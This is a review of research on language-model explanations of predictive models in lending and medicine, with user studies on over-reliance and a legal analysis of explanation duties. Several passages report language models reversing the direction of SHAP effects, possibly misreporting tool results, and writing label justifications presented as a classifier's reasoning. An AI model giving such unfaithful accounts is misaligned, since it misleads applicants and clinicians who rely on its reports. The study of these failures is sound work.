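Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model using TalkToModel and five similar ones using a popular dashboard, which offers much the same information through charts and menus. Afterwards, 73 per cent of the healthcare workers agreed they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard, and 82 per cent found it easier to use.

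This is early evidence that people like asking questions in ordinary language, but how much they like a system doesn't always match how well they do with it. Only 54 per cent of the people trained in machine learning said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel, although they were right on every question they answered with it. One explained that they "would almost always rather look at the data myself".

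Nguyen and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with TalkToModel as the older system. They kept its diabetes model and explanation methods, and replaced only its parser and templates with SimXAI's tool-calling language model. Thirty laypeople used both versions in random order, answering nine questions with each. The table gives the share of correct answers in each study, excluding questions that participants said they could not answer.

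| Participants | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| 45 healthcare workers | Dashboard: 66.1% | TalkToModel: 91.8% |
| 13 people trained in machine learning | Dashboard: 62.5% | TalkToModel: 100% |
| 30 laypeople | TalkToModel: 59.0% | SimXAI: 92.1% |

If "unable to answer" counts as wrong, the laypeople's scores fall to 53.3 per cent with TalkToModel and 84.1 per cent with SimXAI, still a large gap. They also needed about half as many conversational turns per correct answer with SimXAI, and 24 of the 30 preferred it.

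TalkToModel scored 92 per cent in its builders' study and 59 per cent in a study by Nguyen and colleagues, who built a competing system. The two studies had different participants and questions. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included follow-ups such as "How about this patient's BMI?", which depend on the earlier conversation and which TalkToModel handles badly. In both studies, the builders of the winning system wrote the questions. The evidence that the winning system did better is convincing, because each participant used both of the systems being compared, but the size of the improvement would depend on what real users ask.

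Some of the benefit comes from easier navigation. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for a single prediction, which took several steps to look up. The median time per question was 159 seconds with the dashboard and 76 with TalkToModel.

The laypeople's mistakes also show how often users accept a bad answer. They gave 100 wrong answers with TalkToModel and 19 with SimXAI, and with each system they said 24 times that they could not answer. Some of the 100 were probably guesses. But TalkToModel's templates restate what the code ran, so many participants evidently missed a chance to notice that the system had misinterpreted the question. The laypeople still rated the accuracy of TalkToModel's responses at 3.63 out of 5.

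Satisfaction alone can be even less informative. *Looking Through the Deep Glasses* (Spitzer, Celis and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of giving GPT-3.5 explanation data for a model that forecasts the cost of a polymer product. One version had all the data in its prompt, and the other fetched what it needed through function calls. Eleven employees of an industrial company saw both versions' answers to each of their questions side by side. Their average satisfaction was 66.4 per cent with the full prompt and 66.6 per cent with function calls. The researchers had no correct explanations to compare the answers with, so two equally satisfying answers could have differed greatly in accuracy.

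The TalkToModel and SimXAI studies measure accuracy, but only on facts that the system can return, such as a patient's glucose level, the top three features or the prediction after a change. Participants never had to decide whether to believe the prediction.

### Loan decisions before and after advice

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people acted as loan officers. Each person judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy from eleven facts about each, then saw the predictive model's verdict and could change their decisions. The researchers chose the applications so that the model was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot, people without the model's help were right about 60 per cent of the time. Participants earned a small bonus for every right decision, so they had a reason to reject bad advice.

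The five groups of about 61 people differed in the explanations they could consult:

- The first group saw the model's advice and no explanation.
- A dashboard offered five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for testing changes to the application.
- A scripted chat offered the same explanations through buttons, menus and prewritten messages.
- A steered chat added reminders of the three features that the user had named as most important to their own first decision.
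- In the GPT-4 chat, users could type any question, and GPT-4 called the explanation tools and wrote the replies.

| Group | Right final decisions | Final agreement with the model | Switched after disagreeing | AI reliance | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 31% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 57% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
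| Steered chat | 64% | 85% | 57% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 89% | 57% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Explanations made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only the advice stuck with a correct decision 57 per cent of the time. This fell to 29 per cent with the dashboard and 11 per cent with the GPT-4 chat.

The scripted chat also helped people correct their mistakes. When the advice was right, they corrected 60 per cent of their wrong decisions, compared with 35 per cent in the group without explanations. But the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group's average accuracy was below the 70 per cent that people would have reached by following the model on every application.

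The evidence that explanations increased over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that GPT-4 increased it further. The GPT-4 group's self-reliance was significantly lower than the dashboard group's, but not significantly lower than the other two chat groups'. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after the main experiment, outside their preregistered plan, so its participants were not part of the same random assignment.

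The self-reliance scores are rough as well. The model was wrong on only three applications, so each person's score reflects at most three decisions. A participant who started out wrong on all three had no correct initial decision to keep, and the averages depend on how the researchers counted such people.

In every group in the table, people gave up right decisions more readily than wrong ones, which is worrying if the pattern is real. When the model disagreed with them, the GPT-4 group abandoned 89 per cent of their right decisions but only 48 per cent of their wrong ones. This may be partly because the model had made two of its three wrong predictions with high confidence, so the explanations of those predictions could have looked especially strong.

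### Did users overestimate their understanding?

He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works much better than they do. On this account, an officer who has read several clear explanations feels familiar with the model's reasoning and stops questioning its predictions.

The study measured what participants had learnt by comparing the three features each person considered most important with the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups given explanations, but rated its explanations about as clear and useful as those groups rated theirs. Participants who thought the explanations had improved their understanding of the features also tended to have lower self-reliance (correlation −0.29).

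However, the correlation between self-reliance and *measured* understanding was −0.30, almost the same as for perceived understanding. If the problem were an illusion of understanding, people who really knew which features mattered to the model should have resisted its bad advice better than people who only thought they knew. The measure is imperfect, because someone who names the same features as SHAP may have adopted the model's view of the applicant. Even so, people who knew what the model relied on were no better at resisting its mistakes.

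The GPT-4 group's trust ratings are also a difficulty for the idea that GPT-4's fluent replies made people over-confident in the model. If they had, the ratings should probably have been higher, but they were slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations, though not significantly.

He and colleagues did not test for the illusion directly. Psychologists usually do this by asking people to rate their understanding of something, explain how it works, and then rate their understanding again. If the second rating is lower, people had overestimated what they knew. The same procedure would work with a credit model.

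At least two other causes are possible. The GPT-4 group averaged 62 minutes on a study meant to take 30, compared with 22 minutes for the group without explanations. All participants received the same basic payment, so some of the GPT-4 group may have got tired and accepted the advice to finish sooner. Some also asked GPT-4 for its own opinion, with questions such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If GPT-4 repeated the predictive model's verdict, one prediction would have looked like two independent opinions.

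The study did not measure whether GPT-4's replies matched the tools' output, so GPT-4 may also have misreported some of the results. An experiment has to control what the text contains to separate the effects of fluent text from those of false text.

### A narrative about the wrong week

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen and colleagues tested narrative explanations on two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which stood in for human readers. The same two models wrote the narratives, using SHAP values to explain forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In each of five experiments, the language models performed a task with and without the narratives. In the comparisons shown here, they had the forecast, the inputs and the SHAP values in both cases.

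| Task for the judge | Right without narratives | Right with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, repeated to include a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if the inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error for a new week after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from unrealistic inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

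The differences in the first four rows could be due to chance. Lukassen and colleagues take this as evidence that well-written narratives do not help, but the error-estimation tasks are a weak test. In the first two experiments, the judges had to choose between four sizes of error. "Medium" was correct for 29 of the 60 weeks, so always choosing it would have been right 48 per cent of the time, more often than the judges were with or without a narrative. If the information they received could not show how wrong a forecast was, no narrative based on it could have helped.

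The second experiment included a placebo, which was a narrative about a different week. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the matching narrative and 3.90 with the placebo. Accuracy barely changed. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raises confidence, whatever its content.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The increases are small, and the one from the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance. In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the SHAP values and the model's performance figures did not raise confidence significantly. Still, the judges did not become noticeably less confident when given the placebo, a narrative describing the wrong forecast, although they had the SHAP values to check it against.

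The last experiment matters most for credit and medicine. Lukassen and colleagues lowered the recorded recent electricity use in cold weeks and raised it in warm ones, so that it no longer matched the season. They then reran the predictive model and SHAP on these out-of-distribution inputs, and the language models wrote narratives from the new values. The narratives were meant to be faithful to SHAP, but the forecasts they explained should not have been relied on.

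The judges called 30 per cent of these unrealistic forecasts unreliable without a narrative, and 15 per cent with one. The narrative also slightly raised the share of normal forecasts they correctly accepted, from 95.0 to 98.3 per cent. In a set with equal numbers of normal and unrealistic cases, adding a narrative would lower the overall share of correct judgements from 62.5 to 56.7 per cent.

Language models have learned that heating raises electricity use in winter, so the language model could have pointed out that the inputs were odd, but its narratives presented them as if they made sense. Lukassen and colleagues do not know why. Newer language models might be more likely to point out such inputs.

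It is also uncertain how far the results apply to people. A language-model judge's "confidence" is only a number it writes when asked, and the household forecasts carry none of the consequences of a refused loan. Lukassen and colleagues expect fluent writing to sway people more than it sways language models, which is plausible but untested in their study.

### Finding a fact and judging a prediction

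The user studies gave people different tasks, so their results are compatible even though they seem to conflict. SimXAI helped people answer 92 per cent of questions about a model correctly, while the GPT-4 chat, which has a similar design, left people with the lowest self-reliance of any group.

With SimXAI, the officer could learn that the 48-month term added most to the predicted risk for application 412, and that a 24-month term would lower it from 0.62 to 0.51. Both answers would be correct, but neither shows whether the applicant is likely to default. To judge that, the officer needs other information, such as how often the predictive model has been right about similar borrowers, whether the application is unlike its training data, or whether the applicant has just found a better job that isn't reflected in the model's inputs.

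SHAP values add up to the prediction whether it is right or wrong, so a faithful narrative can give equally orderly reasons for a good prediction or a bad one. This is probably why the judges became less suspicious of the unrealistic forecasts. Better response-to-tool faithfulness should therefore help people find facts about a model, but there is little reason to expect it to stop them from following the model's mistakes.

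A faithful explanation can still expose a mistake when one of the reasons is obviously bad. Suppose the officer knows that applicant 412 has no savings at any bank. A faithful narrative would show that the model had counted "no or unknown savings" in the applicant's favour, and the officer could then give the score less weight. If the narrative wrongly listed the lack of savings as counting against the applicant, the officer would see nothing wrong. However, the experiments suggest that users often miss such problems even when the explanation is faithful.

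### When the explanation itself is wrong

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the accuracy of explanations directly, using highlighted graphs instead of text. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one particular stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Highlighting showed people where to look, which they could not easily work out alone because the rest of the curve had similar peaks and valleys.

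For one group, the highlighting covered exactly the right stretch. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more.

| Highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
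| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

When the highlighting was 70 per cent accurate, people did little better than guessing, and lower accuracy had no clear further effect. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent was too uncertain to interpret. Even with perfect highlighting, many participants scored close to chance while others did very well, so an accurate explanation did not guarantee that people learnt from it.

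These percentages can't be converted into sign or rank accuracy, because shifting a highlight is different from reversing what a sentence says. The participants' ratings of their own understanding are more relevant to written explanations. These ratings were related to performance only when the highlighting was fully correct. A bank's customer surveys about its letters may therefore be least informative when the letters are wrong.

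Baer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Philipp Spitzer's team, in which people identified architectural styles with the help of an AI and its written explanations. Incorrect explanations made the people and the AI less accurate as a team, and made people worse at the task when they later worked alone. An applicant wrongly told that a lack of savings counted against them could likewise carry that belief into their next application.

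Readers are more likely to be misled by an error they cannot recognise, and recognising errors seems to depend on expertise. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues took 20 exchanges from real conversations about credit and diabetes models and compared each original template answer with one written by an OpenAI language model. Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople, who could see the explanation method's output, rated both answers from 1 to 5.

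| Factual correctness | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Answers based on SHAP | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts thought the language model's answers were less accurate than the template-based ones, especially when the model reported SHAP values. Among laypeople, neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful overall.

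SHAP scored low because the language model got the direction of some effects wrong. The original system had reversed the direction of its bar charts so that positive bars always pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes used the usual meaning instead. Laypeople still tended to prefer the model's SHAP answers to the templates.

Feustel and colleagues warn that raters often disagreed about factual correctness, so the exact scores are unreliable. Some of the templates were also stiff and technical, which may have made the language model's answers more attractive. But the results suggest that an applicant could prefer a letter with a reversed sign to a correct one.

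None of these experiments deliberately reversed signs in narratives about a predictive model and then had people decide whether to follow the model, which is the test that matters most here. Adding it to He and colleagues' design would be fairly simple. Some participants would receive faithful narratives and others the same narratives with one sign reversed, and the difference between their self-reliance scores would measure the harm.

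### Remedies for over-reliance

Everyone in He and colleagues' study made a decision before seeing the advice, a precaution that gives people a view of their own to defend. Over-reliance remained high, so deciding first clearly wasn't enough. We can't tell whether it helped at all, because the study had no group that saw the advice first.

Other designs try to make people think harder about the advice. Such measures reduced over-reliance in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite. In the study by He and colleagues, a steered chat that reminded users of the features they had first considered important made no significant difference compared with the scripted chat.

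Less over-reliance isn't always an improvement, because people may also start to reject good advice. An officer who becomes suspicious of every prediction will score higher on self-reliance and lower on AI reliance, but may make just as many mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which several interventions reduced over-reliance on language models' advice but did not make reliance more appropriate.

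Showing the model's confidence has a similar limitation. The same paper cites research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. If a model is right in 70 per cent of the cases it marks as 70 per cent certain, its scores are accurate, but they can't show the officer which 30 per cent it got wrong.

More specific information about a model's weaknesses looks more promising. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera et al. (2023) told people which kinds of case an AI system tended to get wrong, which made the joint decisions of people and AI more accurate. Unexpectedly, this was mainly because people relied on the AI more in all the other cases, where it was usually right. They did not consistently get better at correcting its errors in the cases they were warned about. In an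 experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance.

Links to evidence may help users notice errors in a language model's text. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Sources could reduce reliance on wrong answers, as could inconsistencies in the explanations. That research concerned a language model's own answers. In a credit system, the equivalent of a source would be the tool's output shown next to the reply. This could help users notice a reversed sign, but not a bad prediction that the reply reported correctly.

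For such predictions, Lukassen and colleagues propose showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative, where the language model could not soften it. They have not tested this, but it is a better idea than rewriting the narrative because it gives readers information that the SHAP values do not contain.

Researchers could repeat the unrealistic-inputs experiment with loan officers to find out whether the warning works. They would also have to count how often officers rejected sound predictions, since a warning on every application would lead officers either to distrust the model altogether or to ignore the warning.

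## Medical case studies and the legal duty to explain

In 2026, four research teams each connected a language model to a clinical predictive model and tried the combination on the records of past patients:

- Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, predicted which patients would have poorly controlled pain after abdominal surgery.
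- Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, predicted death in intensive care.
- Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, predicted which emergency patients with mental health conditions would be back within 30 days.
- Alili, McKane and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, sorted cancer patients' radiology reports by whether the patient should see an orthopaedic specialist.

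| | Pain after surgery | Intensive care | Emergency returns | Orthopaedic referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | ten models, from logistic regression to combinations of decision trees | XGBoost (decision trees) | XGBoost | RadBERT, a small language model trained to classify reports |
| What the language model received | patient's data, predicted risk, feature attributions | patient's data, predicted risk, SHAP values | the same, plus averages for all patients and risk thresholds | the radiology report and the predicted label |
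| Who judged the text | unnamed checkers, by hand | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with six clinicians | a medical student and a graduate student | software that compared its terms with an orthopaedist's list |
| Cases | 197 patients, 4 of them shown | 120 admissions, 1,080 texts | 100 narratives | 84 reports in the classifier's test |
| Faithfulness to the predictive model | checked, but no error rate given | not measured, only clinical quality | measured | not measured |

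All four studies produced one-off texts. Yeh and colleagues used a sequence of five prompts in one version, but they wrote the prompts in advance and no doctor asked any questions. The AutoPrognosis interface for heart risk comes closer to a real dialogue.

None of the four teams used its system in patient care, which is typical of the field. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reviewed work on anaesthesia and found no prospective trial comparing AI that explains its predictions with AI that doesn't.

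### One error in 100 narratives

Ahmed and colleagues report the most direct evidence on faithfulness. Their two evaluators compared 100 randomly chosen narratives with the patients' records, the population statistics and the SHAP results, and found one error, a figure of 92 that should have been 93. With only 100 narratives, the true share with an error could still be around 5 per cent, but this result is much better than most language models achieved on credit narratives.

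But the check may have been lenient. The evaluators accepted a narrative's main factor if it appeared "at or near the top" of the SHAP summary plot. That plot shows which features matter across all patients, and a feature that matters overall may hardly matter for a particular patient. The results table also lists 99 out of 100 for each of four qualities, including logical coherence and agreement with SHAP, even though the only error was a wrong number, so the four scores seem to reflect a single overall judgement.

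A narrative can also be faithful to SHAP values that are based on bad data. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had converted notes about the patients' lives into categories for the predictive model, and it classified the home environment correctly only 63 per cent of the time. If it wrongly recorded a patient as homeless, the predictive model would use that record, SHAP would assign it a share of the risk, and the narrative would report that share correctly.

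Missing information causes a similar problem. The home environment was "Unclear/Other" for 69 per cent of visits, and such categories were among the top contributors to the predictions. A doctor who reads that an unclear home environment raised the risk may picture unstable housing, when it may mean only that nobody filled in the form. Ahmed and colleagues say that explanations should make this difference clear.

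The predictive model also identified only 34 per cent of the patients who came back. It rated the other 66 per cent as low-risk, so a faithful narrative would explain their absence of warning signs as clearly as it would for patients who did not come back.

### High marks without the predictive model

Yeh and colleagues asked GPT-4o for advice as well as an explanation. Each text interpreted the patient's risk factors, recommended examinations and treatment, set out a follow-up plan and ended with a summary. Yeh's team scored the texts with its own framework, IMPACT, which stands for integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness. The framework has 25 items worth up to 4 points each, for a maximum score of 100.

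The main experiment varied what GPT-4o knew about the predictive model's output. The table gives the average scores.

| Prompt | Patient's data only | With predicted risk | With predicted risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Detailed, in five steps | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Adding the predicted risk and the SHAP values raised the IMPACT score by 1.2 to 5.3 points. Replacing the simple prompt with the five-step one raised it by 20 points, even when GPT-4o had only the patient's data. A text can therefore score 88.6 even if GPT-4o wasn't given the prediction or the reasons for it. This is reasonable for a measure of clinical quality, but it means that a high IMPACT score is not evidence of faithfulness.

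Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the scoring. On 90 earlier texts, its scores had agreed almost perfectly with the clinicians' scores (intraclass correlation 0.979, where 1 is perfect agreement). But those texts came from all three prompts, which differ so much in quality that any two sensible judges would rank them in the same order. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that Claude and a doctor would agree on two texts from the same prompt, and it is no evidence that Claude would notice a reversed sign.

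### Explanations that disagree with the model's own pattern

In the pain study, people checked every narrative against the predicted risk and the feature attributions. Wang and colleagues also told the language model not to add diagnoses, treatment advice or causes. These are sensible precautions, but the paper does not report how many errors the checkers found.

The attributions are a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues' "SHAP-inspired" method replaces one of the patient's features with a value from another patient and records how much the predicted risk changes. Unlike SHAP values, the resulting attributions need not add up to the prediction.

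The method also creates combinations of values that no patient could have. The predictive models used pain scores from four and eight hours after surgery, and the difference between them, called the slope. One woman's scores were 2 and 5, so her slope was +3. Replacing only the slope might change it to −1 while her scores still rose from 2 to 5.

Two of the four published cases show why this matters. The explanation for this woman attributes her predicted risk of 77.3 per cent mainly to the rapid rise in her pain. A man whose pain scores fell from 5 to 2 had a predicted risk of 74.9 per cent, which his explanation attributes to high average pain. But both patients had the same average, 3.5, and if rising pain were so important, one would expect a larger gap between their predicted risks. The patients differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong.

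A third explanation attributes part of a patient's risk to his low body mass index, but elsewhere in the paper the predicted risk rises when the index is high, above about 27. The predictive model may have treated this patient differently from most, or the explanation may be false but plausible, since a doctor would readily believe that a thin 72-year-old is vulnerable. Running the model again with a higher body mass index would help to show which is true.

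A narrative can also misstate what the model predicts. Wang and colleagues defined "poor" pain control as either a pain score of at least 4 after 24 hours or any extra dose of painkiller. When they counted only the pain score, the AUC of one of their best models fell from 0.799 to 0.566, little better than guessing. A narrative that said "this patient is likely to be in severe pain tomorrow" would therefore claim something the model can hardly predict, even if all its attributions were correct.

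### SHIELD justifies a label

SHIELD's classifier, RadBERT, labels each radiology report as no referral, referral, or high-risk referral, which means a bone has broken or may soon break. Llama 3.1 then receives the report and the label, and writes a text supporting the label. It is prompted for findings "that would support NOT referring this patient" when the label is no referral, and for findings that suggest an emergency when the label is high-risk referral.

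Llama receives no information about which words influenced RadBERT, so its text uses the report to justify the label rather than explaining how RadBERT chose it. The justification may match what influenced RadBERT, but nothing in the design ensures this. For example, RadBERT might have learnt to rely on a phrase that one hospital uses in its urgent reports, and Llama would still write about damaged bone.

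Alili and colleagues are open about this for most of the paper. They say they wanted to know whether the text matches clinicians' reasoning "rather than to explain the internal mechanics" of the classifier. But in a figure caption they describe the same text as outlining the reasoning "that led to the initial classification", which Llama had no access to. A doctor could easily mistake the text for the classifier's reasoning too.

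The evaluation compared vocabulary. An orthopaedist had listed 74 terms that matter for referral, and Llama's texts yielded 199 terms, 13 of which were on that list. Software then looked for terms with similar meanings, and gave "femoral head" and "femur" a similarity of 0.944. This comparison suggests that Llama writes about relevant things, but it can't show that a particular finding is in the report or that the finding supports the label.

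RadBERT mislabelled 9 of the 84 test reports. It always identified correctly whether a patient needed a referral, but it marked five high-risk patients as ordinary referrals and four ordinary referrals as high-risk. For the five, Llama is prompted only to explain why the patient should see a specialist. It could answer truthfully without mentioning the danger of a fracture, and its justification would make the wrong label look well founded. For the other four, Llama is prompted to find an emergency. The comparison of terms does not separate these nine cases from the rest.

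A justification is still useful when the reader can check it and has to make the decision anyway. A sentence that points to "cortical thinning" in the report helps an orthopaedic surgeon judge whether the patient's thigh bone might break. How RadBERT weighs words matters much less to the surgeon than to an engineer looking for faults in RadBERT or anyone who wants to contest a decision it made.

The label on the text should make this clear, for example:

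> Findings in the report that support a referral. A language model selected them without knowing how the classifier reached its result.

Asking Llama for the findings on both sides, without giving it the label, would be better still. A surgeon could then see when the evidence was against RadBERT's choice. A cheap experiment could also test the present texts by giving Llama the same reports with the wrong labels and asking doctors to pick out the false justifications. If they can't, the texts provide no evidence that a label is right.

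To explain RadBERT itself, software could delete phrases from the report one at a time and record how the probabilities of the three labels change. Llama could then turn that record into prose, and a researcher could check the prose against the record.

The loan example shows why the distinction matters legally. If a bank told a language model only that it had refused application 412 and asked for reasons, the language model would probably mention the lack of savings. That is a respectable reason for a banker to refuse a loan, but it is not why this bank's model gave a risk of 0.62.

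### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III to the Act. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

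Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so it covers the model behind application 412. According to the online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, it doesn't matter that a loan officer makes the final decision. Most hospital risk scores fall outside Article 86 because the Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk under a different annex, although Annex III does include systems that triage emergency patients.

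It is less clear whether the right already applies. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules for high-risk systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with a later deadline.

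Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions either. On a literal reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

A bank could argue against this reading that the rule classifying systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so perhaps no credit model legally counts as high-risk yet. The applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by referring to a list that already exists.

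The second argument seems stronger where it concerns older models. Under the European Union's amended transitional rule, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" include the organisations that use a system, so a bank that keeps its present model might be exempt from Article 86 even after December 2027. The applicant could answer that the rule is meant to spare companies from redesigning old products, and that explaining a decision requires no redesign. Both arguments depend on how the law is interpreted, and a careful bank would not rely on them in its refusal letters.

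The content of the duty is also open to argument. A letter that cites a lack of savings as a reason for refusing application 412 gives a reason that did not exist, and it's hard to call that a meaningful explanation. But the letter is right about the loan term and the checking balance, and the savings record had the smallest effect of the three, so the bank could argue that the *main* elements were correct. Article 86 sets no standard of accuracy that would resolve this.

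The Act's transparency rules are already in force and cover products that talk to users, whatever their risk class, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). A bank's chatbot must be designed so that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rules do not require the chatbot to report the credit model's output correctly.

### What the EU Court of Justice requires

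EU data protection law already gives the applicant a firmer basis for a complaint. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit standing as too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough.

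The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

A sign error conflicts with the words "actually applied", because the false sentence about savings describes a principle that the bank's model did not apply to this applicant. A SHIELD-style justification would have the same weakness even if every statement in it sounded reasonable, because its writer would have no information about what the model had applied. The Court did not consider text written by language models, so this is a new, though fairly direct, application of its ruling.

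The suggestion about changed data also fits what a predictive model can provide. For application 412, the bank could write that a balance above 200 DM would have led to approval, but a 24-month term would not have. A template could express both results without a language model.

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply to the bank, which has a loan officer. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. In that case, one company produced the score and another used it. How far the same reasoning covers a bank that uses its own model depends on the facts, including how often its officers depart from the score.

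### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law is more specific about what a refusal letter must contain. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

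According to the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the actual reason for denying credit, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. A language model that replaces an odd reason with a more believable one defeats the purpose of this rule.

In such a letter, listing a factor that helped the applicant is enough to make a sign error. The commentary doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can simply list "length of loan" and "checking account balance". Because every item on the list is by definition a reason for the refusal, adding "savings" would be false for application 412 even without a sentence about its effect. The commentary also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so in a model with 17 features, a favourable factor listed by mistake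 could push a real reason off the notice.

The duty to give accurate, specific reasons is settled and does not depend on the technology. How to select the principal reasons from SHAP values is open to interpretation, because they change with the applicant chosen for comparison. How the law would treat a bank that sends a correct notice and then lets a chatbot contradict it is also less clear. Regulation B's rules on reasons concern the notice, so an applicant would probably have to rely on other law, such as the rules against deceptive practices. If the chatbot's false answers went mainly to one group, as they did in some tests of credit explanations, the bank might also face a discrimination claim.

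### When a doctor can check the reasons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which clinical software it will treat as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. Among other conditions, the software must let the doctor independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients.

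The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, describes how a developer can meet this condition. It recommends a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of its validation. The software should also flag missing or unusual inputs. The revision relaxed FDA policy on software that gives only a single recommendation, but the need for independent review comes from the statute. The guidance is not binding, and a developer can propose another way to satisfy the law.

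Suppose a fast heart rate lowered one psychiatric patient's predicted risk of returning, but the narrative said it raised the risk. The doctor would find the fast heart rate in the record and think the explanation was correct, but would have reviewed the wrong basis for the prediction. Such a narrative does not seem to support independent review, although neither the statute nor the guidance sets a maximum error rate. Showing the SHAP values beside the text would strengthen a developer's case.

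SHIELD's justifications do not explain RadBERT, but they may still help under this test because they point to findings that a doctor can look up in the report to reach an independent view of the referral. The developer would still have to describe the classifier and its validation separately. The FDA also considers a doctor unlikely to have time for independent review when a decision is urgent, which could exclude SHIELD's emergency category and many predictions made in intensive care.

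Software outside the exemption may need the FDA's clearance or approval as a medical device, in which case the developer would have to provide evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. If that use includes explaining a prediction, the evidence ought to include how often the explanations misreport it.
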